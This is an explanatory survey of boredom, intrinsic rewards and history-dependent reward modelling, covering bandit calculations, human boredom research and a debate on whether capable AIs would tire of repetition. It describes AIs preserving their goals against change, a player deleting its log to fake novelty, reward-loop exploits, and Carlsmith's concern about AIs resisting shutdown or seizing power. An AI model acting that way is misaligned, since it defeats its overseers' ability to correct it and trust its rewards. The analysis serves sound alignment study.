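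Rewarding changes in belief is better, but it can give an agent more reward for going back and forth than for learning the truth at once. Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible answers, and its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. Learning the truth at once moves each probability by 0.5 and earns 1. If a weak clue instead moves the agent to 75% or 25%, and a second moves it either to certainty or back to 50%, it also earns 1, although half the time it is back where it started. A third weak clue in those cases raises the average reward to 1.25, but the agent still knows less than if it had learned the truth at once.

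Total information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, avoids this problem because it is the same however the evidence is divided. Viteri and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of possible worlds and no discounting, it is always higher for a policy that explores strictly better. Their counterexamples concern optimal policies, so more training would not correct the failures they describe. The proofs do not establish how often such bad trade-offs arise in practical environments.

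### A reward that depends on the agent's past

Intrinsic rewards are non-Markovian in the environment's state. Entering the same room by the same door can earn a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth, although nothing in the room has changed. With random network distillation, the information missing from the state is in the trained network's weights, which depend on everything the agent has seen during training.

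Standard algorithms therefore have to learn from a reward that keeps changing. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the agent's estimate of the area's value. The agent may keep returning for a bonus that has mostly disappeared.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues solve the problem by state augmentation, which adds whatever the bonus depends on, such as the visit counts or the matrix C in E3B, to what the agent observes. This makes the set of states much larger, but they expected neural networks to handle that better than a shifting reward.

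Their experiments mostly support this. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents without any bonus never reached it. Three of the learning algorithms reached it almost every time, but only when they could see the counts. One of these had a recurrent network, which could in principle have learned to count for itself. On the hardest of a series of exploration tasks, the best agent with this extra information scored 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the best agent from a rival method that trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. On an easier version, the rival method scored higher, 0.95 to 0.78.

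### Boredom during training and after it

Most researchers use intrinsic rewards to find a good policy, so it helps if the bonus disappears once the agent has found one. But a designer who wants a music player to keep varying its songs needs a bonus that lasts.

Suppose song A is always worth 10 and song B always worth 8, however often the listener hears them. A music player adds a bonus of 5/√N for the Nth play of a song and always picks the song with the larger total. It plays A twice and then B, because a third A would earn 12.9 and a first B earns 13. It plays B again after it has played A 10 times in total, and then after 31, about 100, 448 and about 14,700 total plays of A. A seventh play of B would earn a bonus of only 1.9, which is less than the 2-point difference in value between the songs, so after exploring both thoroughly the player repeats A forever.

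If the counts reset each evening, the bonus is as large on the thousandth evening as on the first. In an evening of twenty plays, B always comes third and twelfth. A policy trained with this bonus can keep the same pattern after the designer removes the bonus, if it can observe or remember what it has already played. A need that refills can have the same lasting effect if the policy observes the need.

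Resetting the counts is not always enough. NovelD, the other bonus that Malegaonkar and colleagues tested, is available only on the first visit to an observation in each run, but its size comes from random network distillation over the agent's whole life:

bonus = max(w(o′) − αw(o), 0),

where w is the distillation error, o and o′ are the old and new observations, and α is a constant. As w shrinks during training, so does the bonus, even though each run begins with a clean record.

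Malegaonkar and colleagues note that a lasting bonus such as E3B or NovelD, unlike reward shaping, can also change which policy is best. In one version of their invisible-path task, where the agent earned 0.1 for each step forward, adding E3B lowered success from 31% to 18% for a standard recurrent network and from 75% to 61% for a newer design called RetNet. A designer who wants only the task done should let the bonus fade. If variety is part of the goal, the designer has to decide how much task performance to give up for it.

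### Why people get bored

Researchers have drawn on this work in theories of human boredom. A 2025 review, *The Curious U*, explains that learning progress began as a practical method for machines and later became a hypothesis about the brain. Under this hypothesis, curiosity about a task is proportional to the rate of improvement at it. The review adds that there is no single agreed way to calculate progress.

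Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom tracks the value of exploring something else. On their account, an action is worth

Q + VOI,

where Q is the reward a person expects from it on present knowledge and VOI is the value of information, the improvement in later choices that trying it might bring. Continuing with one activity has an opportunity cost, which is whatever the person could have gained from the alternatives. They treat mental fatigue separately, as a signal that it is worth stopping to process what one already knows.

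In their main simulation, one option always gives a reward of 1. The other option's reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at every step, whether or not the agent chooses it. Its expected reward stays at 0, but the longer the agent ignores it, the further the reward may have drifted. An agent that checks loses little if the reward is low, and can keep choosing the option if it is high. The value of checking therefore rises until it outweighs the lower expected reward.

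Another of their models describes the recovery with a formula:

VOI = U₀(1 − e^(−kN)),

where N is the number of trials since the last visit, U₀ is the most the information can be worth and k reflects how often the world changes. Suppose the player whose songs are worth 10 and 8 uses this bonus instead, with U₀ = 5 and k = 0.1. After six plays of A in a row, the bonus for B reaches about 2.3, which is enough to make up the difference, so the player keeps choosing B once in every seven plays. This boredom does not end with training, but the reason for it depends on B being able to change. If B's value is fixed and known, going back to check teaches the player nothing.

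Geana and colleagues reported the most direct evidence in 2016. In three conditions, people predicted numbers that clustered around an average they could learn, were completely random, or appeared on screen before they had to answer. People reported more boredom when their prediction errors were changing less, a sign that they were learning little. When they could move between conditions, they spent the most time on the learnable one, although they would have earned more in the one that showed them the answer. In another experiment, people who knew that an interesting task was coming later found the current one more boring and explored more within it. Their boredom therefore depended on what they expected to do later, as an opportunity-cost theory predicts, but it arose even though they could not leave the current task early.

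*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) argues that opportunity cost is too general an explanation of boredom. People fill in tax returns despite the high opportunity cost, and effort and fatigue also reflect what a person is giving up. The theory also doesn't explain why people prone to boredom often feel an urge to act and then do nothing. A simple need for novelty fits the evidence no better, since a regular family meal can be absorbing and a talk in an unknown language can be dull.

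In one theory, boredom signals a gap between a person's actual and desired levels of mental engagement. The person must have a desired level, track the actual level and compare the two. This resembles homeostasis, with engagement in place of food, and it allows for boredom from tasks that are too hard as well as too easy. Because the desired level can vary, the same repetitive task may bore one person and relax another.

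In some studies, people sat in a room with only their thoughts. Many gave themselves electric shocks that they had earlier said they would pay to avoid, and boredom led to more shocks than sadness did. In another study, people were more bored in a room with activities they were forbidden to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, than in an empty one. This fits the opportunity-cost theory well, because sitting still means forgoing the puzzle. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that the puzzle also raised people's expectations of being engaged. They propose separating the two explanations by changing what people expect before they enter the room. Their account covers more of the known findings than its rivals, but almost any instance of boredom can be made to fit it until researchers measure the desired level of engagement independently.

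Danckert and Elpidorou also connect engagement to learning progress. They suggest that boredom responds both to prediction error and to how quickly that error is changing, which would explain why complete monotony and complete randomness are both boring. They also suggest that a robot with such a signal would work less efficiently but learn more independently.

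## Whether a capable agent would become bored without being built to

Every agent described so far varies its behaviour because a designer gave it a reason to, through its state, its reward or a bonus. This would be unnecessary if any sufficiently capable agent came to dislike repetition without being designed to. People who write about the long-term future of AI have disagreed since at least 2009 about whether this would happen, partly because they use "boredom" to mean different things.

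### Boredom as a human peculiarity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that being capable would not in itself make an agent get bored. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky calls human value fragile because a future missing just one component of it could be worth almost nothing to people.

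The argument depends on the difference between instrumental values, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and terminal values, which it pursues for their own sake. Exploring helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, but they evolved a dislike of repetition that operates whether or not exploring is useful, rather than an ability to calculate when it would be. According to Yudkowsky, most agents that simply maximise expected utility would explore only as much as is efficient, then spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found.

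Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the point in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human curiosity is only one way of gathering useful information. A person might dig up an odd-looking patch of soil out of curiosity and find treasure. An AI could notice that odd patches have sometimes hidden something valuable and check them whenever checking takes little effort, without enjoying it.

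The supplement's example for boredom is an AI that wants tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It spends a million years and one whole galaxy on trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When further improvements become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eats that forever. This is the best plan as long as the taste of a recipe stays the same and the AI's preferences don't penalize repetition.

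Such an AI would have no reason to add the penalty. Suppose it wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can predict that if it gave itself a new source of enjoyment, it would be glad of the change afterwards but would make fewer cubes, so it declines. Another page of the supplement, *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, adds that even an AI that did get bored would not be bored by the same things as a person.

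The same reasoning gives an agent that already gets bored a reason to keep its boredom. The supplement suggests that an AI with built-in curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. That is plausible if the AI only wants the information. If it wants discovery for its own sake, the replacement would take away something it values, just as a taste for novelty would leave the other AI with fewer cubes.

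### Boredom as a means to other ends

Critics reply that an agent that gets stuck will fail at almost any goal. An agent that has to do science, develop technology and build spacecraft cannot succeed by repeating one action, so it will learn to move on when an activity stops helping. On this view, efficient search looks like boredom from outside, because an agent searching a large space should not keep sampling the same part of it. Yudkowsky's optimiser settles into repetition, they argue, only because the example lets it exhaust the space.

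One version of this reply describes a gold-mining agent that never tires of digging holes but gets "bored" with scientific research that leads to no gold. The example supports the critics' claim that useful agents abandon unprofitable activities. But it also supports much of Yudkowsky's claim, since most people would tire of digging holes however much gold they found.

Other critics argue that an AI with a dull goal would still find interesting problems in pursuing it. An AI devoted to paperclips would need mathematics, engineering and perhaps a strategy for meeting aliens, and no general method can solve every mathematical problem it might face. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world committed to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich".

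Evidence from games points the other way. Moderately good players can choose among many distinct strategies, but the number of options tends to shrink as play approaches perfection. The fastest known way to finish some video games is to twitch in place until a bug carries the character to the end. Discovering the trick took interesting work, but every later run only repeats it. Games have fixed rules and a definite end, though, so they may be a poor guide to how long a universe would stay interesting.

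A third view treats human boredom as an innate reward signal, like the fear of heights. A fall would interfere with almost any plan, which helps to explain why evolution produced the fear, but a person on a cliff feels it without having to work this out. Similarly, boredom would be a negative reward that people are born with, whatever they later learn about the benefits of exploring.

If this view is right, greater ability alone would not produce human boredom, but a designer might still include a similar signal. It would be most useful early in training. The designer could reduce it to zero as the agent learned better ways to decide when to explore, just as some novelty bonuses fade once an agent has found a good policy.

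### A million trials of two options

A small bandit problem gives an idea of how much exploring an efficient agent does. One option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent does not know the rates. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that any algorithm that does well whatever the rates are must, in the long run, try the worse option at least a certain number of times. For T trials, that number is about

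ln T / D, where D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

D measures how much evidence each trial provides. A typical trial of the worse option raises the odds that its rate is 50% rather than 60% by about 2%. If the agent has a million trials, it needs odds of roughly a million to one before it can ignore the option. Since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, this takes 13.8/0.0204, or about 680 trials.

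| Total trials | Trials of the worse option | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 338 | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,015 | 0.0001% |

The formula describes the long run, so the first row is only approximate. In a million trials, the agent loses about 68 successes out of 600,000 to exploration.

The logarithm grows without limit, so an efficient agent of this kind never stops trying the worse option. But between the millionth and billionth trials, it tries that option only about once in three million trials. A listener who got bored at that rate would play the same three-minute song continuously for about 17 years before choosing another.

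### When the options can change

The calculation assumes that the success rates stay fixed. Suppose instead that a music player chooses between playlist A, which is always worth 10 per play, and playlist B, which is worth either 8 or 12. At each step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a stranger's edit to B switches its value. Playing B once reveals its current value.

While the player is using B, it notices a fall at once and returns to A. While it is using A, it can only discover an improvement by trying B. Each unsuccessful check costs 2 points, so checking once every L plays costs 2/L per play. Checking too rarely also costs something, because B may already have improved. An improvement goes unnoticed for L/2 plays on average and wastes 2 points each time, which comes to L/1,000 per play. The total,

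2/L + L/1,000,

is smallest when L is the square root of 2,000, or about 45. The player should therefore keep trying B about once every 45 plays for as long as this goes on. If edits were a hundred times rarer, it should check about once every 450 plays.

Competitors can also keep the world changing, and some critics of Yudkowsky argue that boredom would survive among AIs for this reason. They point out that parrots, dogs and people suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins seem not to. The animals that get bored tend to live longer and face more varied conditions, so they have more need to learn. If AIs kept competing, only those that kept learning would stay powerful.

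The comparison is reasonable evidence that learning is useful in a changing world. It is weaker evidence that learning requires a dislike of repetition, and spiders have survived without such a dislike. The argument also fails if a single AI defeats all its rivals, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

### Finding the best option and wanting more than one

The player checks B every 45 plays to see whether the stranger has improved it, not out of boredom with A. If the stranger sent a message after every edit, the player would play only A until it learned from a message that B had improved. These messages would remove the reason for exploring but not a desire for variety. The listener in the two-song example knows exactly what each song is like and still wants to alternate.

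This test separates different claims that are all described as "boredom". The critics are right that a capable agent would avoid getting stuck through ignorance and would keep checking as long as the world could surprise it. But it would not necessarily avoid repetition once it knew what was best. Even the checks can be monotonous, because their timing depends on how fast the world changes, not on how much variety anyone wants.

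Yudkowsky's argument holds for an agent whose reward does not fall with repetition and whose options stay the same. It concerns what the agent wants, so making the agent more capable does not weaken it. The supplement also imagines an AI with 200 strange desires that it adds up into a score. The AI should spend everything on one desire if the score is linear, but divide its resources among many if each desire has diminishing returns. Dividing them would produce more variety than a universe of cheesecake, although the AI might still satisfy each desire in exactly the same way every time.

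The argument that AIs could do without boredom is stronger than the prediction that they will lack it. Evolution turned a useful strategy into something people want for its own sake, and the supplement accepts that training could do the same to language models. An AI rewarded for exploring might come to value exploration even where it had nothing to find. Whether this happens depends on how developers train the AI, so a bandit calculation can't settle it. A later section examines how much current models repeat themselves.

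### What counts as the same thing again

A designer who builds boredom into an agent still has to define repetition. Yudkowsky gives the example of playing one level of a video game forever, with the pixels a slightly different colour on each attempt. The images never repeat exactly, but a person would consider each attempt a repetition.

The two-song player can fail in the same way. Suppose its library also contains a second copy of song A that is very slightly louder and earns the same rewards as the original. Suppose too that one artist recorded both A and B. The best schedule then depends on what the reward treats as a repeat:

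| A play is a repeat if it has the same | Best long-run schedule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| File as the last play | Alternate the two copies of A | 10 |
| Song as the last play | Alternate A and B | 9 |
| Artist as the last play | Play A forever | 5 |

The first definition is too narrow, so the player collects the full reward for freshness while the listener hears one song all evening. The third is too broad because it counts every play after the first as a repeat. A repeated A earns 5 and a repeated B earns 4, so the player has no reason to switch. Only the second definition gives the listener any variety, and it would need revising for a listener who minded hearing the same artist twice.

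Yudkowsky suggests that an activity is old when it has no new insight to offer. This criterion covers both the louder copy and the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating pattern but soon become dull. It does not explain why nobody wants to get bored with breathing. Yudkowsky therefore exempts low-level processes that support everything else, as well as very general activities, such as thinking, that leave room for endless variety. Whether an activity is repetitive depends on the level at which it is described. A chess program, for example, meets new positions in every game, but if it could watch its own code, it would see the same few steps running over and over.

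Learning is an imperfect test in other ways. A listener may have nothing left to learn from a favourite song yet enjoy it again after six months, which is an example of satiation and recovery. Some people happily play the same short racing game thousands of times. They may be noticing small differences or enjoying the company, or they may mind repetition less than Yudkowsky does. A more capable agent could also find patterns that people miss. After ten blues songs, it might have almost nothing left to learn from the next thousand, and drop the genre while its listener was still enjoying it.

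The definition also has to refer to the right history. *Value is Fragile* describes a second mind that feels it is having incredibly novel experiences when it is not. Similarly, a music player that measures novelty against its own log could delete the log, and the next play of A would then count as the first even though the listener remembers the earlier ones.

### Changed descendants and obedient machines

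The dispute about boredom is part of a wider one about whether small errors in an AI's values would ruin the future. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) summarises Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once conditions change, and that few of the possible minds would feel joy or embody anything of value. He objects that this argument would apply equally to human descendants, whom selection and culture will also change. He doubts that joy is so rare or that training reveals nothing about later wants. He adds that people might have a long time to respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like.

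Some defenders answer that AIs might change faster than people. Hanson replies that culture can change human values quickly too. Another difference is that human descendants would start out with boredom, unlike the mind in Yudkowsky's example. That gives them a reason to preserve it but doesn't guarantee that they will. If their sense of what counts as repetition drifted far enough, people today might find their civilisation as monotonous as the endless cheesecake.

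In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith denies that safe AI needs exactly the right goals, though he accepts that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly valueless world. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Such motivations can tolerate some error, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without judging every picture as a person would. Current AIs also learn human concepts early, from human writing, so those concepts are more likely to shape what they want.

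A music player of this kind would only have to change the song when asked and leave the listener free to ask. It would not have to share the listener's boredom. Carlsmith is less confident about more powerful systems. An AI that cared about some long-term outcome might find a harmful way to achieve it that its refusals did not cover. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, inhuman drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over people.

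## What goes wrong when the reward ignores history

Designers often reward an agent on the current state alone, even when they know that people tire of things, because these rewards are easy to write and learn from. How much harm this does depends on how quickly people tire.

Suppose a designer asks listeners to rate each song when they haven't just heard it. Song A gets 10 and song B gets 8, so the designer rewards the music player with 10 for playing A and 8 for playing B, whatever it played before. The trained player plays A forever. Its training log shows a reward of 10 per play, but the listener's enjoyment of A on repeat is only 5 per play. Alternating the two songs would have given the listener an average of 9.

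The loss would be smaller if A kept more of its value when repeated. If a repeat of A were worth r, playing A forever would average r, and alternating would still average 9. The loss from using the simple reward is therefore 9 − r per play when r is below 9, and zero otherwise. The designer can decide whether to ignore satiation here without a full model of it, by checking whether a repeat of the favourite is worth at least as much as the average of the two songs when fresh.

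### Four different errors

Repeating the favourite is the most obvious error, but a reward without memory can also fail to distinguish good schedules from bad ones. If the designer had rounded both ratings to 9, every schedule would earn the same reward. Training would then not favour alternation, which is worth 9 to the listener, over playing B forever, which is worth 4. The result would depend on chance factors such as the player's initial settings, so even if one version passed every test, the next might repeat one song endlessly.

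A reward for an event can lead an agent to repeat that event in a loop. Suppose the player earns a point whenever it adds a song to the listener's favourites. It can add a song, remove it and add it again, which earns 10 points in 20 steps without finding any new music. Metoyer's agents similarly kept dropping a key and picking it up for a fixed bonus. Adding the same song again isn't worth a point even if the listener hasn't tired of it, so the reward needs a record of which songs have already earned one.

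Random switching is harder to notice. A designer who finds the player monotonous might add a bonus for unpredictable choices, and a large enough bonus makes the player choose almost by coin toss. The log then shows the same even split between songs as alternation, but the average is 6.75 instead of 9. Over twenty plays, there is a 77% chance that the listener hears one song at least four times in a row. The designer has to check the order of the songs to find these repeats.

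### Ratings from hungry and sated people

Many designers collect human judgements and train a reward model to predict them, instead of writing the reward themselves. If the model scores each step separately, each score averages over whatever the raters had experienced before that step.

Suppose people rate a bowl of soup 9 when they are hungry and 1 when they have just eaten. A reward model whose only input is the soup, trained to minimise squared error, learns the average rating, which is 5 if half the raters are hungry. An agent trained on that reward serves soup to everyone, including people who are full, if serving nothing is worth 4, and to nobody, including people who are hungry, if serving nothing is worth 6. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of 5 more precise.

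The average also depends on how the designer gathered the data. If a player chooses songs by coin toss, the ratings average 7.5 for A and 6 for B, so the next player repeats A. If a player almost always chooses A, the ratings average about 5 for A and 8 for B, because B is nearly always fresh. The next player then repeats B, even though repeating A would be better.

Comparisons have the same problem. In the standard model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the probability that someone prefers sequence X to sequence Y is

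e^R(X) / (e^R(X) + e^R(Y)),

where R is the sum of the rewards in a sequence. Suppose that listeners follow this formula with their true, history-dependent rewards. They prefer A-then-B (18) to A-then-A (15) about 95% of the time, and B-then-A (18) to B-then-B (12) about 99.8% of the time. A model with one fixed reward per song cannot fit both. Given equal numbers of each comparison, its best compromise values A at 0.09 more than B, and it predicts 48% for the first preference and 52% for the second.

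The raters agree almost unanimously, but the model's predictions are nearly even. This is a sign that the model lacks information the raters are using, though a designer could mistake it for careless rating. A's tiny lead in the predictions is also enough to make the trained player repeat A forever.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's behavior, without using ratings. Its methods commonly assume that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to an exponential of each action's value.

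Suppose a listener chooses songs this way and considers only the next play. The listener picks B about 95% of the time after A, and A about 99.8% of the time after B, so A makes up 51% of all plays. A method that ignores the last song would estimate that A is worth only 0.05 more than B, which suggests that the listener hardly cares which one plays, even though the songs differed in value by 3 or 6 at every choice.

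A similar mistake occurs when a listener wants a balance of songs. With the square-root score from earlier, the best share of A is 61%. Someone with a fixed reward for each song would mix them only if the rewards were equal, so a standard method infers that they are. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, prove that when a person maximises a concave function of occupancy, standard methods can exclude the true reward from the set of possible rewards.

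Çelikok and colleagues give an example that involves caution rather than variety. A ship's captain can sail to ports worth 10, 5 and 1, through waters where sharks carry a penalty of 100. A captain who never made mistakes would head for the best port, but this one is under mental strain, expects to make mistakes and takes the safer route to the second. Standard inference rules out the true rewards because only the best port would be optimal under them. Çelikok and colleagues instead infer a reward that depends on the whole pattern of behaviour. They show that this is equivalent to inferring the rewards in a game with a large population, where each player's reward depends on what the population does.

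An animal's goals can change, as experiments with thirsty mice show. Ten mice with restricted access to water spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations, one of which had a water port. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) explains their behaviour with several rewards, one for each intention. Under a "thirsty" intention, the mice go straight to the port, and under a "tired" one they return to the entrance and stay there. A single fixed reward would have to account for both trips.

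If an animal's chance of switching intentions depends only on its current intention, a mouse is as likely to stop being thirsty after one drink as after ten. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent network to estimate the current intention from everything the animal has done so far. They first tested it on a simulated agent with a hidden frustration counter. Each barrier the agent met made it 15 percentage points more likely to give up, up to a maximum of 90%. The network's estimates followed the counter even though the counter was not part of its input.

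On the mouse data, the method predicted unseen behaviour better than an alternative that adds recent locations to the state, with a log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73 (closer to zero is better). The alternative's number of states also grows quickly, since tracking two locations already requires 127², or 16,129, states. But better prediction does not show that the mice were sated. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse might have left because it had drunk enough or because no water was available.

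### Reward models with memory

Several experiments show that a reward model with memory can recover rewards that a memoryless one cannot. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* tested this on five simulated tasks. In one, treasure is worth nothing until the agent has picked up a key, but the state contains only the agent's position. The models were trained on complete runs with their total scores, then tested on predicting the scores of new runs. The memoryless model had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best of the models designed for the problem.

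In the task most like satiation, a simulated lunar lander earned reward for up to 50 steps on the landing pad, after which it had to take off and hover. Only agents trained with the best model, which had a memory, reliably learned to hover. That model also tolerated label errors. On every measure but one, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels.

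The scores came from a program rather than from people, and none of the five tasks had a reward that fell with use and then recovered. The method also assumes that the person only watches, so it does not cover a bored listener who turns the player off.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human judgements, although the researchers themselves were the judges. They compared pairs of short clips of simulated robots. The reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its reward at each step depends on the preceding part of the clip, and it also learns how much weight each moment should have in the overall judgement. The table gives average scores for agents trained with different rewards:

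| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Memoryless model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a four-legged robot through a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Running and hopping | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

Memory alone does not explain the gains. The recurrent model also has memory, yet it barely beat the memoryless model in the mazes and did worse with the robot arm. The transformer's design and its weighting of important moments probably helped too. The clearest evidence that memory matters comes from a separate demonstration, in which Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned, and an agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn the trick.

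*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) describes an algorithm that infers a reward machine from behaviour, without ratings or comparisons. Each recorded choice includes the events that led up to it. The algorithm starts with a random machine, calculates how well it explains the choices, changes several of its rules at once and usually keeps the new machine if it fits better. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts many worse machines early on, but fewer as the search continues. It also favours simple machines, which helps it choose between similar explanations.

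Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grid worlds. In one, the agent could deliver weak coffee for a reward of 1 or strong coffee for 2. The expert whose behavior the method learned from made mistakes and averaged 1.37 per episode. An agent trained on the inferred machine averaged 2, so the method had recovered the expert's goal despite the mistakes. But the algorithm was given the number of states in the machine and the possible reward values, and a designer studying a bored listener would know neither.

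### What the data can and cannot identify

Even unlimited data may leave the reward uncertain. The choices of the listener who considers only the next play reveal that B is worth 3 more than A after a play of A, and that A is worth 6 more than B after a play of B. Those differences fit the true rewards, which are 5 for a repeated A, 8 for a fresh B, 10 for a fresh A and 4 for a repeated B. They fit equally well if both repeats are worth 0, a fresh A is worth 6 and a fresh B is worth 3. The choices therefore do not show whether a repeated song is still pleasant or worthless. Letting the listener also choose silence would help, because silence provides a fixed point of comparison.

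*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows what optimal behaviour can reveal about a reward machine. If a person acts differently in the same situation after two different histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. The paper's algorithm collects all such pairs of histories and finds the smallest machine consistent with them. This machine is guaranteed to explain the behaviour, but its rewards or structure may differ from the original's.

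The guarantee requires histories of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a robot that patrols four rooms in order, with 16 positions and four machine states, this bound is 256 steps. In practice, histories of six events were enough to recover the machine.

In another example, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success gave a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while the forbidden arrangement gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot could no longer affect its reward, so it moved at random. This made its behaviour ambiguous, and more than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted it. It could be just as hard to tell a listener who is content with every song from one who has given up on the player.

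*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns which events matter as well as how the reward machine responds to them. The algorithm can query how the agent would act after particular longer histories, instead of requiring every history from the start. It still has to observe the agent behaving differently after different histories.

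Data from an agent that already varies its choices may not show that the reward depends on history. Suppose a music player has always alternated between A and B and has collected a thousand ratings. Every play was fresh, so A always earned 10 and B always earned 8. A memoryless reward fits these ratings perfectly, but a player trained on it would repeat A, which earns only 5 per play when repeated.

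Murjani and Patel prove that if two models assign the same probability to everything the existing policy can produce, data from that policy never changes the odds between them. A million more alternating plays cannot show whether a repeat of A is worth 5 or 10. Even a policy that visits every memory state may never take the action that would reveal a difference. Their algorithm compares two specified models. It either certifies that the data cannot separate them or identifies an action that would, along with the situation in which to take it. For the music player, that action is playing A a second time in a row.

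### Leaving goods out of the objective

The errors in the two-song example do limited harm because even a repeated song is worth something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an incomplete objective can do much more harm. In the paper's model, a person values several goods, and the machine's objective counts only some of them. More of any good makes the person better off, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another.

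The machine keeps changing the world to increase the counted goods. If the process settles down, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level, because the machine could have used whatever remained to produce more of a counted good. The main theorem gives conditions under which the person's welfare eventually falls below any chosen level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for the person than that level, and the omitted goods must be able to fall far enough.

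Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if the person's gain from putting a little more of the limited resource into each good falls towards zero as the amount of that good grows, given some technical assumptions about how benefits and resource use add up. Without diminishing returns, an incomplete objective might do no harm. If a unit of x is always worth 2, a unit of y is always worth 1 and both use the same amount of the resource, a machine that turns all of y into x makes the person better off. But if returns diminish, another unit of x is eventually worth less than the y it replaces.

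They illustrate this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective counts only revenue and quality. Suppose these start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
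|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The counted goods were scarce at first, so increasing them helped. The same objective became harmful after the midpoint, although the designers had changed nothing.

One remedy is to update the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough steps make the person better off if the objective always counts the goods that currently offer the largest gain and the machine does not waste resources. This holds until the gains are too close to rank. In the example, the designers should stop or change the objective at the midpoint. If the machine can also hold every uncounted good constant, repeated updates lead to the best possible outcome. This requires people to respond faster than the machine changes the world.

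The theorem is about rewards that omit a good. The two-song reward counts both songs and omits only their freshness. If freshness is also a good, the music player uses it up to get more plays of A. But the value of a repeat of A never falls below 5, so the theorem's prediction of unlimited harm does not apply here.

A very capable agent's objective can still omit something important even if the reward takes history into account. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies fixed rewards that judge outcomes, where an outcome may be an entire history of observations. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces catastrophic results unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right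 amount leads to good results.

### Engagement and lasting satisfaction

Recommenders usually optimise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, because it is easy to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call content ranking perhaps the clearest example of harm from an incomplete objective, and link engagement metrics to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. Their recommender example is invented, so it does not measure how far engagement differs from satisfaction.

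Satiation is one reason measured engagement can diverge from value to the listener. A listener who lets a repeated song play to the end counts as fully engaged both times, even though the second play was worth half as much to them. If the listener cancels their subscription months later, the system may not connect the cancellation to any particular song.

Immediate engagement can be a poor guide even to later engagement. In the advertising simulator that Warlop and colleagues built, planning ahead produced more clicks than always trying to get the next one. This is evidence only about clicks, and people may click on things they later regret.

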